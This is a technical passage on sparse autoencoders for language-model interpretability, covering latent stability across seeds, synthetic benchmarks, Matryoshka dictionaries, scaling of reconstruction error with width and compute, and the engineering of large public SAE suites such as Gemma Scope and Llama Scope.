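Gerasimov and colleagues favor another explanation, that each run may be describing the same information with a different set of directions. The unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same part of the activation space, even though their individual directions differed. They tested this on synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

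This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but GPT-2 is a less extreme case. Its unstable latents spanned an effective 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves much more room for separate features than a plane does. Both explanations may be partly right. Following the same unstable latents into wider dictionaries could help tell the two apart, since rare features should become stable once the dictionary has room for them.

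The unstable latents also contribute little. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Much of what a dictionary captures is therefore reproducible, even when a large share of its latents is unstable.

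### Dictionaries for random models

A clear meaning may be evidence that a latent is a real feature, even if the latent doesn't recur. The usual automatic test has a language model describe the latent from texts that activate it, then checks how well the description predicts where the latent fires. To find out how much a good score proves, researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

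Heap and colleagues (2025) found that latents from SAEs trained on random networks can still receive plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with a random version of GPT-2, where the SAEs again reached high scores. A likely reason is that even a random network gives different tokens different activations. A latent can then fire on one word and receive an accurate description, although the network has learned nothing about that word.

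Stability across seeds did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from the random one. The trained model's SAEs had a large group of stable latents, which nearly disappeared in the random model's SAEs. So the stable latents depend on something the model learned, which can't be inferred from a good description alone.

A different control keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs in which the encoder or decoder is frozen at its random starting values, or the decoder directions are kept close to theirs, while the rest is trained. Shi and colleagues report that these SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the test was to identify a named concept from a single latent, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The trainable parts may account for some of this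 success, but the scores are little evidence of whether the learned directions are the model's own.

The difference is larger in tests with a definite answer. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. Reconstructing the board state from the latents gave a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model, while simple classifiers trained on the activations reached 0.98. The SAEs captured information that the model had learned, but not all of it.

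A count of features based on descriptions therefore needs at least a random-model baseline, and it would still include split and combined latents.

### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features are rare, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The standard test trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples.

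*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains the two main scores. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages how similar the paired directions are. The second measures how well a latent's firing matches the presence of its closest feature. A latent can do well on the first and badly on the second, for instance when absorption stops it from firing in some cases where its feature is present.

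No SAE design recovered the features perfectly, even though the data consisted of the kind of sparse sums that SAEs assume. Shi and colleagues report that in a set of SAEs trained on this data, the average similarity between paired latent and feature directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 to its closest feature, so the SAEs had learned a good deal, but many latents were mixtures or poor matches.

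An SAE can reconstruct data more accurately without learning better latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an SAE that selects latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the remaining error. It reconstructed the data well by using the overlaps between true features, but it did not learn the features themselves.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found an even larger gap when all 3,200 synthetic features were equally common and the SAEs had 3,200 latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three features, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9% of the 3,200. The data contained the same definite list of features in each case, so an SAE's failure to recover a list doesn't prove that none exists.

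These benchmarks can't show what happens when a dictionary has more latents than there are features. SynthSAEBench uses a quarter as many latents as features, on the assumption that SAEs for language models are always too narrow. If that assumption is wrong, the extra latents may split features or represent combinations of them, which this test would not reveal.

### Several levels in one dictionary

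Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, try to keep general latents intact while adding specific ones. The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses a series of sizes, for example the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each of these sets must reconstruct the activation by itself:

Loss = ‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₄₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₆₀₀₀‖²

Here x̂₁₀₀₀ is the reconstruction from the first 1,000 latents, and the other reconstructions are defined the same way. Versions with a sparsity penalty add one for each set of latents.

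This removes much of the reward for absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 1,000 and the "short" latent is not. If the general latent does not fire on "short", the smallest set cannot reconstruct that part of the activation, and its squared error rises by 1. The general latent therefore has to fire even though a specific one exists later in the order. Absorption can still occur between two latents that enter at the same level.

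On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for both directions and firing, despite reconstructing the data relatively poorly. Shi and colleagues report a similar pattern from SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 SAEs on language models. At about 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design led on five of eight measures. Absorption worsened for every other design as the width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

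Some of those measures are unreliable. On one, a perfect dictionary made from 4,096 of the true synthetic features ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The advantage on absorption doesn't depend on that measure, but the comparison evaluated each SAE only once.

The design also relies on the data being hierarchical. With the 3,200 equally common features, which had no hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE matched only about one (0.03%). Its success on hierarchical data is good evidence that nesting can recover a hierarchy that exists, but doesn't show that a language model's features form one or which sizes to choose for the nested dictionaries.

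### A fixed list or a level of detail

Some researchers conclude from these results that the model has a definite list of features, which current SAEs recover imperfectly. Others conclude that a dictionary describes the model at a level of detail the researcher chooses, and that no width is final.

Leask and colleagues frame the disagreement around canonical units, which would be unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They conclude that SAEs don't find such units at any single width, because the novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete and the meta-SAE suggests that many latents in large ones are combinations. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose also treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, with categories that can always be divided further.

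A defender of the fixed list can reply that these are faults of the method. The sparsity penalty favors absorption and combinations even when the true features are known, so finding either in a language model is weak evidence about the model itself. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run, and that half contributed more than the rest. Better designs also reduce some of the errors. Leask and colleagues themselves say they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

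This reply shows that a fixed list of features could exist, but the synthetic tests can't show that it does, because their designers built the list into them. Matryoshka SAEs don't settle the question either. Defenders of the list can see them as a better way to recover general and specific features together. Skeptics can see them as several descriptions in one dictionary, and the researcher still chooses how many levels to include and where to stop.

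The model's behavior could provide better evidence. If later layers respond differently to each of the eleven San Francisco latents, the model uses the finer distinctions. If they respond only to what the eleven share, the extra latents describe variations that make no difference to the model. Shi and colleagues discuss a case in GPT-2 where SAEs spread a two-valued property over at least ten latents, and they found no study showing that those latents have separate roles.

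The phrase "all the features" means something different under each view. If there is a fixed list, it refers to a definite number. A count of latents can be too high because of splitting and combinations, or too low because some rare features have no latent. A method that recovered the list should eventually stop finding new features as the width grows, and repeated runs should agree. Neither happened with the dictionaries compared here. Distinct latents kept accumulating in the GPT-2 series, and agreement between runs fell with width on Pythia.

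If there is no fixed list of features, "all the features" needs a standard to define it, such as a maximum reconstruction error or a latent for every concept above a given frequency. The number of latents and the compute needed to find them depend on that standard.

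## How reconstruction improves with latents, data and compute

Reconstruction error is the easiest of these standards to measure. Researchers can train many SAEs on the same model, varying the width, sparsity or length of training, and record the error of each. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2024 to plan their largest dictionaries.

### Error and compute

For a fixed activation dimension and batch size, the compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its width multiplied by the number of training steps. The same compute budget therefore allows a wide dictionary trained for few steps or a narrow one trained for more. In Anthropic's April 2024 updates, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues varied both on a small four-layer transformer and looked for the lowest loss at each budget. Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the lowest loss fell roughly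 as a power of compute. The best width and the best number of steps also grew as powers of compute. Width grew somewhat faster, though the team warned that this difference could change at larger budgets. They used these trends to decide how long to train their dictionary with 34 million latents.

The loss in those sweeps includes the L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly show how much of the activation is missing. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, so they could report the error by itself. In Anthropic's tests, TopK SAEs also balanced error and sparsity better than SAEs with an L1 penalty. The OpenAI team took activations from GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. They divided the squared error by the error from always guessing the mean activation, so a normalized error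 of 0.24 means that the SAE explains 76% of the variance.

For the best SAE at each budget, they found

error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

where C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The experiments ran from about a billionth of GPT-4's compute to about a hundred-thousandth.

| C | Normalized error from the formula | Within the tested range? |
|---|---|---|
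| 10⁻⁹ | 0.41 | Yes, but the smallest SAEs were off the trend |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 | Yes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | Yes |
| 10⁻³ | 0.19 | No |
| 1 | 0.15 | No |

Increasing compute tenfold removes only 18% of the error above the constant 0.09, and halving that excess takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the formula held over another factor of 100,000 in compute, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave 15% of the variance in one layer unexplained.

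The constant is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. Its value is uncertain because all the measurements lie far above it, but this has little effect on the extrapolation to C = 1. A formula without the constant, matched to the same error and slope at C = 10⁻⁵, would give 0.13 instead of 0.15.

Gao and colleagues call this way of comparing SAEs "arguably unprincipled", because a wider SAE can lower its error without having better latents. Choosing 32 active latents from 65,536 conveys at most about 390 bits, while choosing 32 from 16.8 million conveys up to 650. The wider SAE can therefore describe the same activation in more detail, which alone would improve reconstruction to some extent.

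### Width, sparsity and training length

The team also trained SAEs until the error had nearly stopped falling. With N latents, of which k are active on each token, the error at that point was approximately

error = 0.61 k^0.26 N^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 k^−0.085

The second term is again a floor, but this one depends on k. The table shows the formula's results for three values of k.

| Active latents k | Exponent for width | Floor | Error with 10,000 latents | Error with 100,000 latents |
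|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Adding latents reduces the error more when k, the number of latents that can be active at once, is larger. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents at k = 32, but only 12 times as many at k = 512. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial when the two are about equal.

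The two formulas give different floors for the reconstruction error. Under the width formula, a dictionary with k below about 1,200 could not reach an error of 0.15 at any width, but the compute formula gives that error at C = 1. Both floors come from curves fitted to much larger errors, so neither reliably estimates how much an SAE can eventually explain.

The exponent's dependence on k also complicates the frequency model, where the exponent is supposed to reflect how common the features are or what shape the manifolds have. The value of 0.181 that Zaher and colleagues cite for GPT-4 matches this formula at k = 50. A different k would give a different exponent for the same model and layer, so the exponent can't depend on the features alone.

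At a fixed width, changing the sparsity can affect the error as much as a large change in width. In Anthropic's April 2024 updates, Conerly and colleagues report SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model. Raising the penalty λ from 2 to 10 reduced the average number of active latents from 82 to 9 and increased the normalized error from 0.10 to 0.25. With an average of 33 active latents, the error was 0.16. The OpenAI formula gives an error of 0.42 for GPT-4 at nearly the same width and sparsity.

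The layers and methods differ, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern across models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture. With k = 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The width that works well on a small model is therefore a poor guide to the width a large one needs.

Training a wider SAE to convergence takes more tokens, but the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents, N. It was proportional to about N^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and N^0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, 100 times as many latents need about 20 times as many tokens and about 2,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues note that tokens can't keep growing more slowly than latents forever, because the number of tokens each latent can learn from would approach zero.

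The frequency model predicts the opposite, that data must grow faster than the number of features. The difference probably comes from how the team defined convergence. They stopped training when the average error stopped improving, but rare features barely affect that average, so many of them can still have no latent at that point.

### The GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents

The largest SAE in the OpenAI study had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 per latent. In some of the team's other experiments, up to 90% of latents died when the team did nothing to prevent it. The team kept this to 7% in the largest SAE by starting each latent's encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector and adding a second training loss that made dead latents reconstruct what the active ones missed.

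About 15 million latents were therefore alive, compared with 11.7 million in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which was twice as wide. Both teams used the same test for dead latents. The comparison shows that a wide dictionary need not have a large share of dead latents, though a latent revived by training may not represent a feature.

Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train this SAE to convergence, so it isn't a proper test of the width formula at 16 million latents. They also cut the training text into passages of only 64 tokens. Tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, perhaps, they thought, because more features are active there, so the error could be higher on long documents.

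To see how much the missing part matters to GPT-4, the team replaced the activations at that one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage to the model's predictions from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The equivalent in training compute is more informative, because language models improve slowly with compute and slightly worse predictions can correspond to a large reduction in training compute.

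### What the remaining error contains

Both formulas fitted much better with an error floor than without one. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, because an SAE with enough latents could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct all of them perfectly.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that some of the activation has little structure for a dictionary to learn. In an extreme case, SAEs trained on random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell as N^−0.04, where N is the number of latents. For activations from GPT-2 Small, which also have 768 dimensions, it fell as about N^−0.26. At these rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and 34 million times as many for noise. If an activation contained both structure and noise, the error would fall quickly at first and then almost stop. Over a limited range of N, the remaining error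 would look as if no number of latents could remove it.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B to collect the error vector (the activation minus its reconstruction) for about 247,000 tokens. They then fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the activation and tested it on held-out tokens.

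About half of the error vector was predictable this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and was lower for wider ones. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear fit explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

Missing features would make the error predictable. Suppose that each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ, and that the features have perpendicular directions yᵢ of length 1. A linear map that keeps only the directions of the missing features then returns exactly the part that the SAE left out. The squared length is also predictable, by taking the inner product of the activation with the vector

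a = Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ

where the sum runs over the missing features. Each one that is active adds sᵢ × sᵢ to the result, which is its share of the squared length.

The SAE's own mistakes, such as assigning the wrong strength to a feature it has learned or using a threshold that turns off a latent that should be on, are harder to predict with a linear map. Engels and colleagues therefore think that missing features, along with dense structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture, mostly belong to the part of the error that a linear map can predict, and that the rest of the error comes mainly from the SAE's mistakes.

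Several tests support this division. In the middle layers studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the width grew at fixed sparsity, while the predictable part shrank. When new SAEs were trained on each part of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents, the SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained and the other left 59%. The latents of the predictable part's SAE were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable.

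These differences are small, so the unpredictable part may still contain some features. The reasoning also assumes that the missing features occupy different dimensions from the learned ones, which can't be true of all of them if the model has many more features than dimensions. The method failed when Engels and colleagues tested it on simulated activations made from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even when missing features were the only source of error, the linear map failed to recover all of them. It worked much better on simulated data built from a real SAE's directions.

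The team also tried a more powerful encoder, keeping each SAE's decoder and searching for a better set of active latents on every token. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents by the encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of that part.

Large and small SAEs also reconstructed the same tokens poorly. On Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's per-token squared errors by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's errors. If each context were hard only because one or two features were missing, the error should have dropped sharply wherever the larger SAE had gained the right latent, rather than by about the same proportion everywhere. The result is still compatible with a very long list of rare features, because a difficult passage could contain so many of them that even a much larger dictionary finds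 only a few.

The error is therefore unlikely to consist only of rare features that a wider dictionary would find. In the SAE with 16,000 latents, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error were about equal in size, and the unpredictable share grows as the predictable part shrinks. A figure such as 30% unexplained variance therefore can't be converted into a number of missing features. The unpredictable part still matters, because adding either part back into the reconstruction on its own improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

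### Fresh and repeated activations

An SAE can train on the same activations more than once, so it may need fewer distinct activations than the number of tokens it processes. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) varied these two numbers separately. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, with four widths from 16,000 to 128,000 latents and an average of 32 active latents per token. Some runs used a new activation at every step, while others reused a small set of activations up to 128 times.

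Explained variance rose quickly as the number of distinct activations grew, then levelled off. The results below are for the largest budget, 1.28 billion activations including repeats.

| Latents | Best explained variance | Different activations needed to come within 0.005 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80–160 million |
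| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160–320 million |

The number of activations needed doubles each time the width doubles, and comes to between 1,200 and 2,400 per latent. The lower figure in each row is the smallest set that passed the test. The next smaller set was half that size, so the true minimum could be anywhere from 600 to 1,200 per latent. Because the tested sizes are so far apart, the data are also consistent with growth anywhere from about N^0.67 to N^1.33, where N is the width.

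Beyond this point, repeating activations was nearly as good as using new ones. Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of a set of U different activations, each repeated R times after its first use, as an equivalent number of new activations:

U × [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R is much smaller than R*, a repeated activation is worth almost as much as a new one. If R is much larger, the repeated data is worth close to U × (1 + R*) new activations in total, and more repetition adds almost nothing. The fitted R* is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000. For the widest SAE, eight passes over 160 million activations are worth about 910 million new ones. Using 1.28 billion new activations instead would raise the explained variance by only about 0.003.

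The fitted explained variance approaches 0.76 as latents and data grow without limit, which leaves an error of 0.24 at this sparsity. This is close to the floor of 0.20 in the GPT-4 formula for k = 32, although the two studies used different models. Koriagin and colleagues ran each combination in the main experiment only once. They also didn't test any dictionary wider than 128,000 latents, so the ratio of activations to latents may not hold for dictionaries with millions of latents.

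Repetition can't help with features that are missing from the set. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is absent from all U activations is

(1 − p)^U

If a feature has a frequency of one in a billion, the chance that a sample of a billion activations misses it completely is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 3 billion activations, and reducing it to 1% takes 4.6 billion. These figures assume that tokens are independent. Real tokens aren't, because a rare subject tends to come up many times in one document and nowhere else, so a sample of the same size is more likely to miss the subject completely.

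The same formula shows why a plateau in explained variance doesn't mean there is enough data to learn rare features. The 160 million activations that were enough for the widest SAE have an 85% chance of containing no example of the one-in-a-billion feature. Since the feature contributes almost nothing to the average error, its absence would not noticeably change the explained variance. An SAE would probably need more than one example to learn the feature, and if it needed 1,000, it would have to be trained on about a trillion different activations.

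### Lower error and better latents

Researchers use reconstruction loss because they have no direct measure of whether a dictionary is good, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space. Those latents would only be a list of possible activations.

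Dictionaries of practical size improve with width on several tests. The OpenAI team chose 61 properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best identified each one. Wider SAEs for GPT-2 Small generally had better matches. In the SAE with 16 million latents, these matches began to develop only after about 10 billion training tokens. Because the team chose the properties itself, the test shows little about rare or unexpected features.

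As the number of active latents (k) increased, the SAEs for GPT-2 Small reconstructed activations better and at first identified the chosen properties better, but simple word patterns explained their latents less well. At k = 512, which is large for activations with only 768 entries, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret.

The way a dictionary works can also change substantially while its loss barely moves. In cases described in Anthropic's April 2024 updates, halving the number of latents and doubling the length of training changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, but reduced the average number of active latents by 30%. Lindsey and colleagues warned in the same updates that the link between loss and useful latents is imperfect and might fail at large enough scale.

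The replay experiments show a milder version of the problem. Koriagin and colleagues trained on 640 million activations and found that getting close to the best automatic interpretability score took two to four times as many distinct activations as getting close to the best explained variance. As the set of activations grew, reconstruction improved, but feature absorption rose at two of the three widths tested.

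Latents also become harder to check directly as they become more specific, and larger dictionaries have more of these specific latents. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" gets a high score on a common automatic test, because the test gives too little weight to cases where the latent should stay silent. They also looked at random examples of text that activated their latents, not only the strongest ones, and concluded that many of these activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They thought that better methods, more latents and more training might solve this.

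## What large training runs have used

In published large training runs, developers have divided their budgets between wide dictionaries and many layers. Anthropic trained 34 million latents on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained 16 million on one layer of GPT-4. Other developers have trained much narrower dictionaries on every layer of smaller models and released most of them publicly.

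*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large public collection of dictionaries, which covers three sites in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends this to all five sizes of Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's release announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives the amount of data stored. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers the same three sites in Llama 3.1 8B and adds transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input.

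Two newer suites cover Alibaba's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the residual stream of seven models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qwen3-Instruct suite, which covers the chat versions of three Qwen3 models.

| Run | Models | Layers and sites | Latents per dictionary | Total latents | Tokens per dictionary | Stored activations | Compute or hardware |
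|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Claude dictionary, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 34 million | 34 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Largest GPT-4 dictionary, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, one layer | 16 million | 16 million | 40 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | All layers, three sites | 16,000 to 131,000 on all layers; up to 1 million on three | Over 30 million | 4 to 16 billion | About 20 pebibytes | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; TPUv3 and TPUv5p chips |
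| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers, three sites and transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | 21 million | Not disclosed | None | Total not disclosed |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All layers, three sites and transcoders | 16,000 and 262,000 on all layers; up to 1 million on four | Over 200 million | Not disclosed | About 110 petabytes of data | Not disclosed |
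| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All layers, residual stream | 32,000 to 131,000 | 26 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3-Instruct, June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All layers and three sites for 1.7B and 4B; residual stream in nine layers of 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 9 million | 5 to 9 billion | Not disclosed | 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs; hours not disclosed |

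The totals for the last four rows are calculated from the published widths. They count each combination of model, layer, site and width once, although most developers also trained versions with different sparsity. Gemma Scope has just over 400 SAEs by this count, and over 2,000 when those versions are included. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) lists more transcoders for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

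No run in the table used very wide dictionaries on every layer of a model. The widest dictionaries trained on every layer have 262,000 latents each, 1/128 as many as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Gemma Scope has about as many latents in total as that Sonnet dictionary, but they are split across more than 400 dictionaries.

Lieberum and colleagues trained million-latent dictionaries for only a few layers in Gemma Scope, partly because of the compute required. Each has eight times as many latents as a dictionary with 131,000 and was trained on twice as many tokens, so it took about 16 times as much compute. Three of the wider dictionaries therefore took about as much compute as 48 of the narrower ones. The team prioritized covering every layer because researchers need dictionaries at every layer to trace a computation through the model.

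Adding up latents across layers also means counting some concepts several times. When McDougall and colleagues combined latents from dictionaries at different layers, they found many that represented roughly the same concept. The total of more than 200 million latents in Gemma Scope 2 is therefore weak evidence of how many distinct features the Gemma 3 models have.

### Running the model

Training a dictionary begins with running the language model on text and recording its activations. The compute for this step grows with the number of tokens and the size of the model, but does not depend on the width of the dictionary. Recording more layers adds little compute, because one pass through the model produces the activations of every layer.

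A few activation vectors are far longer than the rest, and they can dominate the squared error and cause sudden jumps in the loss. If an SAE misses the same proportion of two vectors and one is 100 times as long as the other, the longer vector's squared error is 10,000 times as large. Deng and colleagues found these long vectors most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially at the first token of a sequence, and removed them from the training data. The Gemma Scope team left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

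The typical length of an activation can also differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, so a sparsity penalty that works at one layer could be far too strong or too weak at another. Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each site by a constant that made their average squared length 1, which let them use similar settings everywhere.

The choice of training text matters too, because an SAE may work less well on other kinds of text. He, Shu and colleagues trained on documents cut off at 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by taking SAEs trained on ordinary text and training them further on conversations. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs also use activations from chat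 models, but their training text is educational web pages.

### Storing activations or producing them as needed

An activation takes up far more space than the token it came from. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 8 kilobytes, which He, Shu and colleagues compare with 2 bytes for the token itself. The space needed to store activations is

tokens × D × bytes per number × layers × sites

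This formula does not include the width of the dictionary. For Gemma 2 9B, D is 3,584 and the developers used 4 bytes per number, so storing the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer takes about 115 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues report about 17 pebibytes (19 petabytes) for all the layers and sites of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Extra tokens for the widest dictionaries and the activations from Gemma 2 27B brought the total to about 20 pebibytes. Gemma Scope 2 stored about five times as much.

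Even at this scale, storing activations was cheaper for them than running the model again. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them. Storage is especially useful when researchers try many settings, because every SAE for a site can read the same files. Researchers who know all the settings beforehand could instead train all the SAEs during a single run of the model.

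It is also hard to read the files quickly enough. An SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B processes a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips (Google's AI processors). That is about 91,000 activations, or 1.3 gigabytes, per second. A narrower SAE processes each activation with less work, so it needs data even faster. If the disks can't keep up, the chips sit idle much of the time, even though the loss looks normal.

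The Gemma Scope team had several training jobs share a server, which read each batch from disk once and kept it in memory for all of them. Some jobs ran faster than others, so a slow one could miss a batch and receive it on a later pass through the data. As a result, the SAEs were not always trained on the same data in the same order.

He, Shu and colleagues did not save activations to disk. Their language model fills a buffer in memory with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. When the SAE has used half the buffer, training pauses while the language model refills it. They report that this lets them train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model with a single Nvidia A100 GPU. But they have to run the language model again for each additional SAE width at the same site.

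A possible compromise is to store fewer activations and train the SAE on them several times. Koriagin and colleagues found that repeated activations were nearly as good as new ones for reconstruction, though a small set is still likely to miss rare features.

### Shuffling

Activations from the same document tend to resemble one another. If a whole batch came from an article about football, training would adjust the latents useful for football and leave the rest almost unchanged. The next batch might adjust the same latents in a different direction. Developers therefore shuffle the activations so that each batch draws from many documents.

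Shuffling is easy when all the activations fit in memory. When they don't, reading them from disk one at a time in random order is very slow, because disks read long continuous stretches much faster. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this became a serious problem even for the one-layer model of 2023. The team had 100 billion activations of about 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

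The first shuffling method split the work among many jobs. Each job read the entire dataset but wrote only its share of the shuffled result, so shuffling 100 terabytes with 100 jobs means reading 10 petabytes. Shuffles that had once taken hours eventually took days.

The method that replaced it works in passes:

1. Each job reads a different part of the dataset, shuffles it in memory, and divides it among 100 numbered files.
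2. File 1 from every job together contains the activations for the first hundredth of the final order, file 2 contains those for the second hundredth, and so on.
3. Each hundredth still needs shuffling. If it fits in memory, a job loads and shuffles it. If it doesn't, the jobs repeat the procedure on that hundredth.

Each extra pass lets developers shuffle 100 times as much data. In Anthropic's example, a job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, so two passes are enough for 10 terabytes, three for a petabyte and four for 100 petabytes. The 115 terabytes from one site in Gemma 2 9B would take three passes. Developers can shuffle separate layers independently, so covering more layers means more shuffles but no extra passes per shuffle. They can't do this for a dictionary that spans several layers, because each token's activations from those layers have to stay together.

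For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used an approximation that needs fewer resources, shuffling the activations only within groups of about a million. If each passage of text has 1,000 tokens, such a group contains about 1,000 passages, and a batch of 4,096 activations has about four from each on average. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this systematically.

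The guess is reasonable for common features but less certain for rare ones. A group of a million activations fills about 244 batches. If a rare subject comes up in only one passage, all its examples fall within those batches, and the SAE may train for a long time without another example. The average loss would hardly show this, so researchers would have to check rare concepts directly.

### Splitting a dictionary across processors

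The memory an SAE needs grows in proportion to its width. For each parameter, training usually stores the value, the gradient and two running averages that the Adam training algorithm keeps. At 4 bytes each, these take 16 bytes. An SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B has about 7.5 billion parameters and would need 120 gigabytes, more than a single A100 can hold.

Data parallelism splits training across several processors by giving each a complete copy of the SAE and a different part of the batch. The processors must combine their gradients after every step, which means exchanging a number for each of the SAE's 2 × D × N weights. This method also doesn't help if a single copy is too large for one processor.

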